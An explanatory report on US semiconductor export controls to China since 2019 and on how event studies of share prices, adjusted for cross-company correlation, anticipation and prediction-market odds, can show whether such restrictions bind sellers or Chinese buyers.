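# Market and Financial Evidence on Whether Semiconductor Export Restrictions Bind

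## What it means for a chip restriction to bind

Semiconductor export restrictions are government rules that limit the sale of computer chips, and of the machines that make them, to foreign buyers. The United States began tightening such rules on individual Chinese companies in 2018 and extended them to whole classes of advanced processors and chipmaking tools in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS gave its aim as impairing China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a longer effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies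 can obtain for frontier AI models.

Most of the financial evidence concerns the seller. Investors in Nvidia, the US company whose processors dominate AI computing, care about lost sales, and they care about a Chinese laboratory's stock of processors only as far as it affects those sales. A fall in Nvidia's share price therefore does not by itself show that China is short of chips.

### Seller and buyer

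A restriction binds when it changes what happens. It binds the seller if the seller loses sales it would otherwise have made. It binds the buyer if the buyer ends up with fewer chips or less computing power than it otherwise would have, or gets them only at a higher cost. Both tests compare the outcome with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes, rather than with the year before. A Chinese company that doubles its computing power under a restriction might have tripled it without one.

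Suppose a US chipmaker sells 1,000 processors a year to a Chinese cloud company at $30,000 each, and Washington then forbids the sale. If nothing else happens, the chipmaker loses $30 million in annual sales and the Chinese company loses 1,000 processors. But if a Singapore firm buys the same processors and resells them to the Chinese company, the chipmaker still earns its $30 million and the Chinese company still gets its processors. The only visible change is that the chipmaker's accounts record the sale under Singapore instead of China. If the Singapore firm adds a 20 per cent markup, the restriction binds only the buyer, which pays $36 million instead of $30 million.

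A shortage can widen the gap between a restriction's effect on the seller and its effect on the Chinese buyer. When processors are scarce, a chipmaker that loses a Chinese customer can sell the same goods to an American one. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that after BIS issued a new rule in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia would lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, whereas Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the order backlog would prevent any effect on total revenue. If Kress is right, the rule will not reduce Nvidia's total sales even if it deprives Chinese companies of every processor it covers. The opposite is just as possible. If a Californian toolmaker loses an order to a Japanese rival whose machine does the same job, the toolmaker bears the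 whole loss and the Chinese factory is hardly affected.

Two things complicate the buyer's side. First, a company can use chips it doesn't own. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains remote access as the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. A Chinese developer that rents 1,000 processors in Malaysia gets the computing power without importing anything, and the chipmaker still makes its sale. Second, the Chinese government can also limit imports. After the United States agreed to license Nvidia's H200 processor for China, Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A shortage of H200s in China in late 2026 is therefore poor evidence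 that a US rule binds.

### The legal tools

The basic instrument is the licence requirement, under which an exporter must apply to BIS before shipping a controlled item to a given destination. Depending on how BIS reviews applications, the requirement can amount to a ban or to little more than paperwork. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application against set criteria. In August 2025 BIS ended an arrangement that had let a few foreign chipmakers send US tools to their factories in China without licences. It announced at the same time that it intended to grant licences to keep those factories running but not to expand or upgrade them (BIS, *News and Updates*).

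A broad chip rule imposes a licence requirement on exports of a class of chips or tools to whole countries. The Entity List imposes one on named organisations, usually with a presumption of denial. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the list. According to BIS, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A single objecting department can therefore keep a company on the list for years, which should make a listing harder to reverse than a licensing policy. The list also includes companies outside China. In November 2026, BIS added the Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other firms over suspected chip diversion, as Pereira (2026) reported in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

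These tools would have little force if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's leading processors. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US control to items that companies make abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment. Some versions of the rule apply to classes of chips and others to particular customers. Blank Rome (2024) describes one that covers foreign-made items for companies marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List. The rule also covers ordinary goods. Between September 2020 and September 2024, the German company Bosch sent about $72 million of sensors and automotive software from outside the United States to the Chinese telecommunications group Huawei and its affiliates without the necessary licences. BIS announced a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026.

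### Credibility

Companies and investors respond to what they expect of a rule, and the text is only part of that. Credibility can be written as a product:

credibility = expected enforcement × expected duration

Here enforcement is the share of forbidden sales that people expect the authorities to stop, and duration is the number of years they expect the rule to last. If a rule threatens $10 billion of sales a year and investors expect it to stop 80 per cent of them for five years, they expect $40 billion in lost sales. They would expect the same loss if the rule stopped 40 per cent for ten years, but only $2 billion if it stopped 80 per cent for three months. The formula does not discount future sales. It also treats enforcement and duration as independent, although officials may well lose interest in policing a rule that they expect to give up in negotiations. Finally, it uses a single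 value for enforcement, although the authorities may stop every direct shipment to China and very few of those that pass through Singapore.

In February 2026, BIS fined the US toolmaker Applied Materials $252 million for exporting to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a licence. In 2021 and 2022, the toolmaker had sent about $126 million of ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to the Chinese company. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most that the statute allows, and came about four years after the shipments. Both the delay and the ceiling on fines weaken deterrence. A seller with a 50 per cent profit margin that considered only this fine would expect to profit from an illegal sale if it put the chance of punishment below 25 per cent. Real sellers also risk criminal charges and the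 loss of export privileges, so their threshold must be lower.

How long a restriction will last has been harder to predict. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the suspension to the trade truce between the United States and China, in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare-earth exports. An investor valuing the rule's effects in late 2025 therefore had, in effect, to forecast a diplomatic negotiation. BIS can still reinstate the rule without further notice.

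### The measures since 2019

| Date | Measure | Content and later history |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei joins the Entity List | Suppliers need licences to sell it controlled US goods |
| 7 October 2022 | First broad chip rule | Licences for advanced processors and chipmaking tools bound for China |
| 17 October 2023 | Revision of the 2022 rule | New performance test, more countries; in effect from 17 November 2023 |
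| 2 December 2024 | Package on chipmaking | 140 additions to the Entity List; wider control of foreign-made goods |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing; BIS declined to enforce it on 13 May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | The government reversed course in July 2025 |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to China | BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026 |
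| 16 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | In effect from 19 November 2026 |

Most of these measures have more than one date, which matters when matching them with share prices. The 2022 rule went on public display on 7 October, according to BIS's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS announced its revision on 17 October 2023 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), but the formal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), appeared on 25 October and set a start date of 17 November. The government imposed the H20 requirement by informing Nvidia directly, without a public rule, and investors learned of it from the company's securities filing of 15 April 2025.

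A seller can adapt to a chip restriction by redesigning its product. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with versions of its processors that exchanged data with one another more slowly and so fell outside the limits. In 2023, BIS replaced its interconnect speed test with one based on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch shipments through intermediaries. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Each redesign saved some of Nvidia's Chinese sales but gave Chinese buyers a weaker product than they would have chosen, so the rules partly bound both sides.

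The December 2024 package targeted China's capacity to make its own chips. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) counts 140 additions to the Entity List, most of them in China. A companion rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended controls on foreign-made goods. Six weeks later BIS issued the most ambitious of these rules, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced processors worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and set national allocations for some of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule,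 which then lost all credibility even though its text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

The H200 policy relaxed the review but kept the licence requirement. The Federal Register notice (2026) caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers and requires buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that independent US laboratories must also test the chips, and that chips passing through the United States on the way to China incur a 25 per cent tariff. Even in a licensed sale, the buyer may therefore get fewer chips, or pay more for them, than in an open market.

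### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule is the first aimed directly at rented computing. BIS had previously advised that providing computational capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will serve a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates TPP from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. Twelve million units equal the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 processors, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale considers the threshold low. The same limit applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any other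 country under a US arms embargo.

BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading work across several connected sites. They also need separate authorisation to use imported chips for a new purpose. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access for training models that then go to Chinese companies. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

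A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the product, quantity, performance and parties for each transaction, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company that rents capacity above the threshold to Chinese customers still needs a licence.

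The press release from BIS (2026) is dated Sunday, 15 November, but the agency's news list gives the 16th. Either way, US shareholders could first trade on the announcement on Monday the 16th.

The rule may not last in its current form. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it, so WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that an older provision already required licences where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's account of these past arrangements contestable. The outcome of this dispute will determine whether some earlier rentals were legal.

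Within days, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop server shipments to four of the five countries, and banks held back about $500 million in credit for a Singapore company that planned to lease capacity to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to press reports in The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. These reactions suggest that the companies and their lenders expect enforcement, at least for the next few months.

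### Which side each kind of evidence observes

The share prices of US chipmakers and toolmakers reflect the expected effect on sellers. They move when investors revise their profit forecasts, before anyone has lost an order. Reported sales, write-downs and company forecasts also show the effect on sellers, but mostly after the fact, and their geographic breakdown can mislead. For example, Nvidia booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to The Independent Singapore, but that sum includes some revenue from Taiwan and China.

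The share prices and accounts of Chinese companies give more direct evidence about buyers, but they measure profit rather than computing power. A Chinese chip designer may profit from a restriction that stops its customers from buying foreign processors. Trade records and criminal investigations track goods between seller and buyer. They can reveal the Singapore firm in the example above, but they miss the developer who rents computing power in Malaysia, because no goods cross the Chinese border.

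The price of restricted chips inside China is the most direct financial evidence of how a restriction affects buyers. If a processor costs more there than where it is sold freely, the difference measures what the buyer pays to get around the rule. A small difference is harder to interpret, because it can mean that chips arrive easily or that fewer companies want to import them, since they can rent capacity abroad and Beijing is pressing them to buy domestic processors.

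## How an event study measures a share-price reaction

Shares in chip companies rise and fall every day, whether or not BIS has announced anything. An event study tries to isolate the effect of an announcement by comparing a share's return around the announcement date with the return it would probably have had without the news. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997), a standard introduction to the method, explains that if investors respond to news rationally and at once, a few days of prices can measure an effect that might take months or years to appear in a company's output.

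### The procedure

The researcher begins by identifying day 0, the first trading day on which investors could act on the news. The event window is the set of days over which the researcher measures the reaction. It usually includes at least day 0 and the day after, because a company or agency may publish news after the market closes.

The next step is to estimate the share's normal return from an earlier period, the estimation window. MacKinlay gives the example of the 120 trading days before the event window. The two windows should not overlap, or the reaction itself would distort the estimate of what is normal. The simplest estimate is the share's average daily return. The more common market model also takes account of what the rest of the market did:

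Rₜ = α + βMₜ + εₜ

Here Rₜ is the share's return on day t and Mₜ is the return on a broad share index. The coefficient β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, so a share with a β of 1.5 typically rises 1.5 per cent when the index rises 1 per cent. The constant α is the share's average daily return apart from the market's effect, and εₜ is the part of the return on day t that α and the market don't explain. Researchers estimate α and β by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared values of εₜ. The standard deviation of εₜ, written σ, measures how much the share moves on an ordinary day for reasons unrelated to the market.

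The Fama-French three-factor model adds two more influences:

Rₜ − Fₜ = α + β(Mₜ − Fₜ) + s·SMBₜ + h·HMLₜ + εₜ

Fₜ is the return on a safe asset, such as a US Treasury bill. SMBₜ is the return on small companies' shares minus that on large companies' shares. HMLₜ is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value minus the return on expensive ones. The coefficients s and h measure how much the share's return moves with each difference. Extra factors usually improve the estimate only slightly, according to MacKinlay, but they help more when all the companies belong to one industry, as they do in most studies of chip rules.

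The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that the model predicts. With the market model, this is:

ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + βMₜ)

Adding up the abnormal returns over the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return:

CAR = sum of ARₜ over all days in the window

The last step is to test whether the CAR is larger than chance would explain. If the daily remainders are independent of one another, their variances add up, so a window of L days has a standard error of σ√L. The test statistic is:

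t = CAR / (σ√L)

If the event had no effect, t would lie outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. The formula leaves out the error in estimating α and β, which is small when the estimation window is long.

### A worked example

An invented chip company has an α of 0.05 per cent, a β of 1.5 and a σ of 2 per cent. BIS announces a new restriction on the morning of day 0.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
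|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.40% | +0.65% | −0.20% | −0.85% |
| 0 | −1.20% | −1.75% | −7.00% | −5.25% |
| +1 | +0.60% | +0.95% | −0.30% | −1.25% |

On day 0 the model predicts 0.05 − 1.5 × 1.20 = −1.75 per cent. The share fell 7 per cent, so the abnormal return is −5.25 per cent. The three abnormal returns add up to a CAR of −7.35 per cent. The standard error is 2 × √3 = 3.46 per cent, so t is −2.12, which is just significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimate is still very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −14.1 to −0.6 per cent.

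A longer window would weaken the test. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, used 11 days, from day −5 to day +5. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, used 31, from day −10 to day +20. If the invented company had the same CAR, t would be −1.11 over 11 days and −0.66 over 31 days. Both studies can use long windows because they average over many companies and announcements. MacKinlay calculates that when CARs have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a test detects a true effect of 2 per cent 17 per cent of the time with one company and 99 per cent of the time with 20 independent companies.

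Long event windows are also risky for shares that have been booming. Suppose a chip company beat the market by 0.4 percentage points a day throughout the estimation window. The model then predicts that it will beat the market by another 12.4 points over a 31-day event window. If the boom ends and the share only matches the market, its CAR will be about −12 per cent, even without bad news.

### Dating a chip rule

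MacKinlay warns that event studies work less well for regulation than for company news such as mergers. Officials and politicians often debate a regulation for months, and share prices adjust gradually as adoption becomes more likely. If investors already gave a chip rule a 60 per cent chance, the announcement can move the price by only 40 per cent of the full effect. To capture the earlier price changes, researchers can date each leak and count it as an event, or start the window earlier, though a longer window increases the standard error.

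A fall in the days before the announcement can come from a leak or from a poor model of normal returns. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) re-examined companies that joined the S&P 500, whose shares had seemed to drift before the announcement. The drift disappeared once the paper accounted better for the companies' exposure to wider market movements. In the study by Crosignani and colleagues, the CAR first becomes significantly negative on the day before the announcement with a three-factor model, but on the day itself with a five-factor model. The three-factor result alone is therefore not enough to infer that someone had leaked the news.

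Entity List additions pose a more basic problem, because the date on the official list is usually too late to use as the event date. Liu and colleagues found that BIS's list documents give only a listing's effective date, whereas press reports often appeared 1 to 13 days earlier. They therefore used the date of the earliest report they could find for each addition. Crosignani and colleagues, who collected the notices' announcement dates by hand, put the usual delay between announcement and effect at five calendar days. A three-day window centred on the effective date would miss most of these announcements, and the researcher might conclude that investors had ignored the listing. The delay can be longer for broad chip rules. BIS announced its 2023 revision a month before it took effect.

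Time zones can shift day 0 as well. At 10 in the morning in New York, the exchanges in Taipei and Shanghai have already closed. Nvidia's shares can react to a morning announcement at once, but TSMC's Taipei shares can't react until the next day. Holidays may lengthen the delay. BIS released the first broad chip rule on Friday, 7 October 2022. Shares in Shanghai could first react on Monday the 10th, and those in Taipei, where the 10th is a national holiday, on Tuesday the 11th. A study that used 7 October as day 0 for all three markets would record no reaction in Asia on that day. The later Asian reaction may also include the effect of weekend news. TSMC also has shares listed in New York, so a study can compare them with Nvidia's over the same trading hours.

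The market index should also cover the same trading hours as the stock. Taipei closes before New York opens, so a US index return for a given date covers news that Taiwanese investors had not yet seen. Comparing a Taiwanese company's returns with same-date US index returns would usually make its estimated β too low. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using a Chinese market return for Chinese suppliers and a US one for American suppliers.

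### Other news and the choice of benchmark

An abnormal return includes the effect of everything that happened to the company that day. If a chipmaker warns of weak profits on the morning of a new restriction, researchers cannot separate the two effects using its share price alone. They can drop companies with other major news, or check whether the result depends on one or two companies. BIS can also create the problem by announcing several measures at once. Its December 2024 package combined Entity List additions with wider controls on goods, so a toolmaker's return that day reflects both.

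Earlier restrictions can also contaminate the estimation window. Chip rules have followed one another so closely that the 120 days before one announcement often contain another. Crosignani and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating normal returns from 150 to 50 days before the event and by requiring at least six months between successive events for the same supplier. Liu and colleagues count only the first listing that affects each supplier.

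Nvidia is so large that a fall in its shares lowers the benchmark index and distorts the measured reaction. Suppose Nvidia makes up 8 per cent of the index, has a β of 1.5 and falls 10 per cent because of a new rule. Its fall lowers the index by 0.8 per cent, so the market model attributes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 points of Nvidia's loss to the market. The measured abnormal return is −8.8 per cent instead of −10. An unaffected company with a β of 1 shows an abnormal gain of 0.8 per cent. The distortion can be much larger with an index of chip companies. If a rule lowers every share in such an index by 10 per cent, a company with a β of 1 will show no abnormal return.

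The simplest remedy is an index that leaves out the affected companies. An equally weighted index also helps, because each company in an index of 500 then counts for only 0.2 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu propose synthetic control, which builds a portfolio of unaffected shares whose past returns closely match those of the affected ones. The portfolio's return after the announcement is the estimate of the normal return. For chip rules, it is hard to find unaffected shares whose returns resemble Nvidia's.

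The choice of model matters most on days when the market moves sharply. If a share's true β is 1.5 and the researcher estimates 1.3, the error is 0.2 percentage points when the market moves 1 per cent, but 1.2 points when it moves 6 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a study of companies with political connections to the incoming Treasury Secretary in 2008, when the market moved by more than 6 per cent on several of the event days. The large effect in the original study disappeared when they used synthetic control. They find that the traditional method remains reliable over short windows when there are many events with effectively random dates, because positive and negative errors on different days offset each other. A broad chip rule has a single date, so there are no errors from other dates to offset its own.

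### Many companies, one day

Averaging over many companies reduces noise only to the extent that their noise is independent. When a rule affects 50 chip companies on the same day, a rumour about AI demand or Taiwanese politics can also move all their share prices. The market model does not remove the effect of industry-specific news, so a fall in all 50 prices may reflect the rumour rather than the rule.

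The size of the problem follows from the variance of an average. Let N companies each have abnormal returns with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between any two of them. The average of the N returns contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each worth ρσ² on average, all divided by N². This simplifies to:

variance of the average = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The usual formula gives the variance as σ²/N, so it understates the true variance by the factor in brackets and the standard error by the square root of that factor. With N = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Its square root is about 2.43, so the true standard error is about 2.43 times the usual one.

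In the worked example, each company's three-day CAR has a standard deviation of 3.46 per cent. For the average of 50 companies, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.49 per cent, but the correct figure is 1.19 per cent. An average CAR of −2 per cent would therefore have a t-statistic of −1.7, not the −4.1 that the usual formula gives. The 50 companies provide only as much information as 50/5.9, or about 8.5, independent ones. Adding more companies helps little, because with a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand provide less information than ten independent ones.

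Kolari and Pynnönen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, built this term into a widely used test. The original test divides each company's abnormal return by that company's usual volatility and then judges the average by how widely these scaled returns differ across companies on the event day. This allows for the fact that news makes all shares more volatile. But companies that move together also differ less from one another, which makes the average look too precise for a second reason. The corrected statistic is:

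corrected t = t × √[(1 − ρ) / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)]

For N = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the correction multiplies t by 0.39. Researchers estimate ρ by averaging the correlations between the companies' remainders in the estimation window. They assume that the event doesn't change the correlation. If a chip rule makes these shares move together more than usual, the correction will be too small.

Without a correction, false positives are common. Kolari and Pynnönen calculate in *Event-Study Methodology*, an earlier version of the article, that with 50 companies and a correlation of 0.1, a test meant to give a false positive 5 per cent of the time gives one 42 to 44 per cent of the time. They also drew 250 random samples of 50 US electronics companies and assigned each sample a random date. The average correlation was only 0.033, yet one common uncorrected test still found an effect in about 25 per cent of the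 samples. Chipmakers and toolmakers are a narrower group than electronics companies, so their correlation is probably higher.

Entity List studies have an advantage here, because BIS has added companies on many dates. If the 50 companies fell into five groups of ten, each with its own date, and returns on different dates were independent, the bracket would shrink from 5.9 to 1.9 and the standard error would rise by only 38 per cent. In practice, the companies are spread less evenly across dates. In Liu and colleagues' data, the number of affected US suppliers jumps in May 2019, when BIS listed Huawei, so they use the Kolari-Pynnönen correction.

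### Placebo dates

For a rule with a single date, a researcher can instead check how unusual share-price movements were that day. This is most useful for comparisons between companies. *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?* (Allen, 2021), for example, examined whether US suppliers with closer ties to the sanctioned companies reacted more strongly. Such a comparison removes the effect of news that moves all suppliers' share prices equally. But companies that sell a lot to China may also be larger or more dependent on smartphones than the rest, and news about large companies or smartphones can make the two groups' share prices diverge on any day.

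*Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. It tested whether the daily returns of US companies from 1991 to 2021 were related to eight characteristics, such as size, debt and tax rate. If no relationship exists, a test at the 1 per cent level should still find one on about 1 per cent of days. For typical characteristics, the tests found one on more than 20 per cent of days. Ordinary standard errors would have to be two to three times as large to bring that rate down to 1 per cent. Allowing for correlation within each industry, a common remedy, still left false positives on 18 per cent of days on average.

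The alternative, which Cohn and colleagues trace to a 1986 article by Sefcik and Thompson, treats earlier days as placebos. The researcher computes the difference between exposed and unexposed companies on the event day, then repeats the calculation for each of the 199 trading days before it. The p-value is the share of placebo days on which the difference lay further from its average than it did on the event day:

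p = (number of placebo days with a larger deviation) / 199

Suppose companies with large Chinese sales fell 3 percentage points more than their peers on the day of a chip rule, and the average difference over 199 earlier days was zero. If the gap exceeded 3 points, in either direction, on 20 of those earlier days, the p-value is about 0.10 and the reaction is unremarkable. If the gap was that large on only one earlier day, the p-value is 0.005. This method needs no formula for the correlation between companies, because that correlation also affected the gaps on the earlier days. It also allows for the occasional extreme days that make an ordinary t-test reject the null hypothesis too often. The same count works for one company's abnormal returns.

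The drawback is a weaker test. For many characteristics, Cohn and colleagues could detect an added effect of half a percentage point per standard deviation more than 75 per cent of the time, but for company size the rate fell to around 50 per cent. They also offer a version that gives less weight to companies whose returns move together. It detects effects of a quarter of a percentage point 1.2 to 2.9 times as often.

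A small p-value shows that the day was unusual, but the cause could be a profit warning rather than a chip rule. The placebo days must also resemble the event day in other respects. If the market was calm for most of the preceding ten months and turbulent in the week of the announcement, almost any difference in that week will look exceptional. Including the dates of earlier chip rules causes the opposite error. The 199 trading days before President Trump's H200 announcement of 8 December 2025 include the H20 licence requirement of April and its reversal in July. Unless the researcher removes those dates, reactions to earlier policy will count as ordinary noise and make the December reaction look less unusual than it was.

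## Why the same fall in a share price can mean a strict control or a weak one

Suppose an event study finds, beyond reasonable doubt, that a new chip rule lowered a chipmaker's share price by 2.1 per cent. The rule may be strict, with half of its effect already in the price, or it may be a weak rule that took everyone by surprise. A simple model, which is only an illustration with invented numbers, shows how both can produce the same fall:

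abnormal return ≈ −(1 − a) × s × q × (1 − d) × (1 − k)

| Term | Meaning | Strict rule | Weak rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Probability that investors already gave the rule | 0.5 | 0 |
| s | Share of the company's value that comes from the restricted sales | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| q | Share of direct sales that investors expect to stop for good | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| d | Share of the stopped sales that return through third countries | 0.25 | 0.3 |
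| k | Share of the remainder that the seller resells to other customers | 0.3 | 0 |
| | **Abnormal return** | **−2.1%** | **−2.1%** |
| | **Buyer's loss of supply, q(1 − d)** | **60%** | **21%** |

The strict rule stops direct sales worth 8 per cent of the company's value. A quarter of these sales return through third countries, which reduces the loss to 6 per cent, and sales to other customers make up 30 per cent of that, leaving 4.2 per cent. Investors had priced in half of this remaining loss before the announcement, so the share price falls by 2.1 per cent on the day. The weak rule stops sales worth 3 per cent of the company's value, and rerouting reduces the loss to 2.1 per cent. No other customer wants the chips, and investors hadn't expected the rule, so the share price also falls by 2.1 per cent on the day.

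The buyer's loss depends only on q and d. Anticipation changes when the seller's shares fall, and resale sends the chips to someone else, but neither gets processors to China. For this purpose, d should include chips that Chinese customers use remotely.

A fall in the share price therefore sets a minimum for the buyer's loss. Dividing 2.1 per cent by s gives 0.21. Since neither (1 − a) nor (1 − k) can exceed one, q(1 − d) must be at least 0.21. It could be as high as 1, so the fall sets no useful maximum. Calculating the minimum requires knowing s, but company accounts usually give China's share of revenue, which differs from its share of value if Chinese sales are more profitable or growing faster than the rest. If s were 0.05, the minimum would be 0.42. The minimum also fails if the buyer can get an equivalent product from a Japanese rival, or if the announcement leads investors to expect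 further restrictions, because the fall then includes the expected cost of those too.

### Anticipation

The factor (1 − a) follows from how investors price an uncertain event. Let V be the company's value without the rule and L the fraction it would lose under the rule. Before the announcement, the shares are worth the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

aV(1 − L) + (1 − a)V = V(1 − aL)

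Afterwards they are worth V(1 − L). The return is −(1 − a)L / (1 − aL), which is close to −(1 − a)L when L is small. For the strict rule, the exact return is −2.15 per cent. In *What Were the Odds?*, Langer and Lemoine (2020) use the same relationship to argue that an event study gives only a lower bound on an event's full effect unless researchers know the event's prior probability.

When investors expect an event, the share price change when it happens can be much smaller than the event's full effect. *Identifying the Heterogeneous Impact of Highly Anticipated Events* (Borochin, Celik and colleagues, 2022) examines how the US tax cuts of 2017 affected the value of 100 companies. It estimates that, 30 days before the law passed, investors gave it a 95 per cent chance of passing. A conventional event study put the gain in value at 0.68 per cent, but the paper's estimate of the full effect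 is 12.36 per cent. Without outside information on the probability, a conventional study cannot distinguish an unimportant event from an important one that investors already expected.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies with large and small Chinese sales. When most of the effect is already in the price, only a small difference between companies is left to appear on the day of the event, and ordinary noise can hide it. In simulations by Borochin and colleagues, the correlation between companies' true and measured effects was 0.89 when investors had beforehand given the event a 1 per cent chance. It fell to 0.44 at 80 per cent and 0.2 at 96 per cent. A researcher could therefore misidentify which chip companies a widely expected rule hurt most.

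Researchers also cannot always go back to a date before the leaks began. The methods that Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu examine require that the event did not affect prices until a known number of days before it occurred. There may be no such cutoff for a chip rule that was publicly debated for a long time.

### Recovering the prior probability

Researchers can sometimes look up *a* in prediction markets, which trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A price of 24 cents implies a probability of about 24 per cent. *How Prediction Markets can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) reviews ways of combining these prices with share returns. If the probability moves substantially before the announcement, researchers can compare its daily changes with those of the share price. For the strict rule, each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability should lower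 the share price by about 0.42 per cent.

Such contracts exist for chip policy, but their prices don't always match. In May 2026, prices on two prediction markets implied that the chance of AI chip export licensing becoming law was 24 per cent on Kalshi and 34 per cent on Polymarket, according to Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%*. At these levels, the gap has little effect on the estimate. If a share fell 2 per cent when the bill passed, the full effect would be 2.6 per cent using Kalshi's figure and 3.0 per cent using Polymarket's. The gap matters much more for a rule that investors think almost certain. If the two markets' prices implied chances of 85 and 95 per cent, a fall of 0.5 per cent would imply a full effect of either 3.3 or 10 per cent.

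The forecasting question also has to match the announcement. Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* asked about exports to China before 14 March 2026. Because it covered only better chips, the forecasts don't give a probability that the H200 itself would be approved. Langer and Lemoine add that many prediction markets have little trading and that their participants may hold different beliefs from shareholders.

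Their own solution uses share options, which many more people trade. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, and a put option gives the right to sell at one. Consider a put on a chipmaker with a strike so low that the option is likely to pay out only if Washington issues the rule. If it costs $0.60 on the day before the announcement and $1.50 the day after, and nothing else has changed, investors gave the rule a probability of at most 0.60/1.50, or 40 per cent. This is an upper bound because the put might have kept some value without the rule. If that value was $0.20, the probability p solves:

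0.60 = 1.50p + 0.20(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.31. Researchers never observe the $0.20, so they look for options that would have been almost worthless if the event had gone the other way.

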